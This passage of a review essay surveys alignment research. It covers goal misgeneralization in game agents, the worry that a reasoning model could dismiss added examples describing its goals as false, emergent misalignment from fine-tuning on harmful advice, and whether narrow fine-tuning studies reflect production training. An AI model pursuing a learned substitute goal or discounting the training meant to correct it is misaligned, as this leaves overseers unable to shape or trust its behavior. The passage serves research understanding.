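The simple-game experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) illustrate the difference. Agents trained by nearly every method did well on levels where the intended goal and an easier substitute led to the same behavior. On levels where the two goals conflicted, the agents that failed still pursued the substitute competently. Testing only on levels where the goals agree would not have revealed the problem.

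Developers can write such conflicting examples only for confusions they have thought of. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if a model has learned the wrong goal, measures that usually improve generalization may do harm. More varied formats, for instance, could make it pursue that goal competently in more places. Adding good examples may not be enough either. *Selective Generalization* reports that including alignment data isn't sufficient protection, and finds a consistent trade-off between improving capabilities and keeping a model aligned.

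According to the proposal itself, training a model to reason about its goals could backfire. If a few added examples describe the model as wanting one thing while the rest of training rewards another, a model that reasons well may conclude that the added examples are false. Developers also can't use a scenario from training to test how the model handles situations it hasn't seen, so they have to hold back whole kinds of situation from training, including some of the ones they worry about most.

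### Do small experiments represent production training?

Much of the evidence about how the effects of training spread comes from fine-tuning on one narrow dataset. In *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025), Cloud and Slocum give three main reasons to doubt that the results apply to how AI companies train models. Narrow data leaves most of a model's behavior unchecked, so it can cause strange side effects that a broader dataset would have corrected. It can also make the training subject come up in unrelated contexts. And what the model learns may be more fragile. Slocum trained models to believe false facts and found that they brought them up in barely related conversations. When the training data also included generic text, the models still believed the facts but seemed less preoccupied with them.

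The linear account gives the first reason some support, since ordinary examples in the training data can cancel part of the spillover from harmful ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* supports the second. It also compares the pretrained and chat versions of three models and finds no clear trace of chat training like those left by narrow training.

However, in the same study, models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice still became misaligned when the researchers mixed in unrelated chat data. The subject of the advice affected the rate of misalignment far more than the mixing did. This suggests that emergent misalignment isn't just a product of narrow data.

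Results can also change when researchers move closer to production conditions. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, documents about AI had the expected effects on questions that resembled them. But on the chat tests, training on documents about either good or bad behavior led to scores at least as good as those of a model trained on neither. The researchers suggest that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent subject, whatever behavior they described. A small experiment that used only questions resembling the documents would have misled researchers about the documents' effects in practice.

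Cloud and Slocum still see value in narrow experiments. Some customers do fine-tune and deploy models on narrow data, and the later stages of production training are much narrower than pretraining. A well-understood mechanism can also justify extrapolating from a narrow experiment. When the mechanism isn't well understood, they suggest mixing the narrow data into a broader dataset and checking whether the effect survives. This check would be especially useful for studies of emergent misalignment, because the rates they report are weak evidence of what the same bad examples would do as a tiny fraction of a company's training data.
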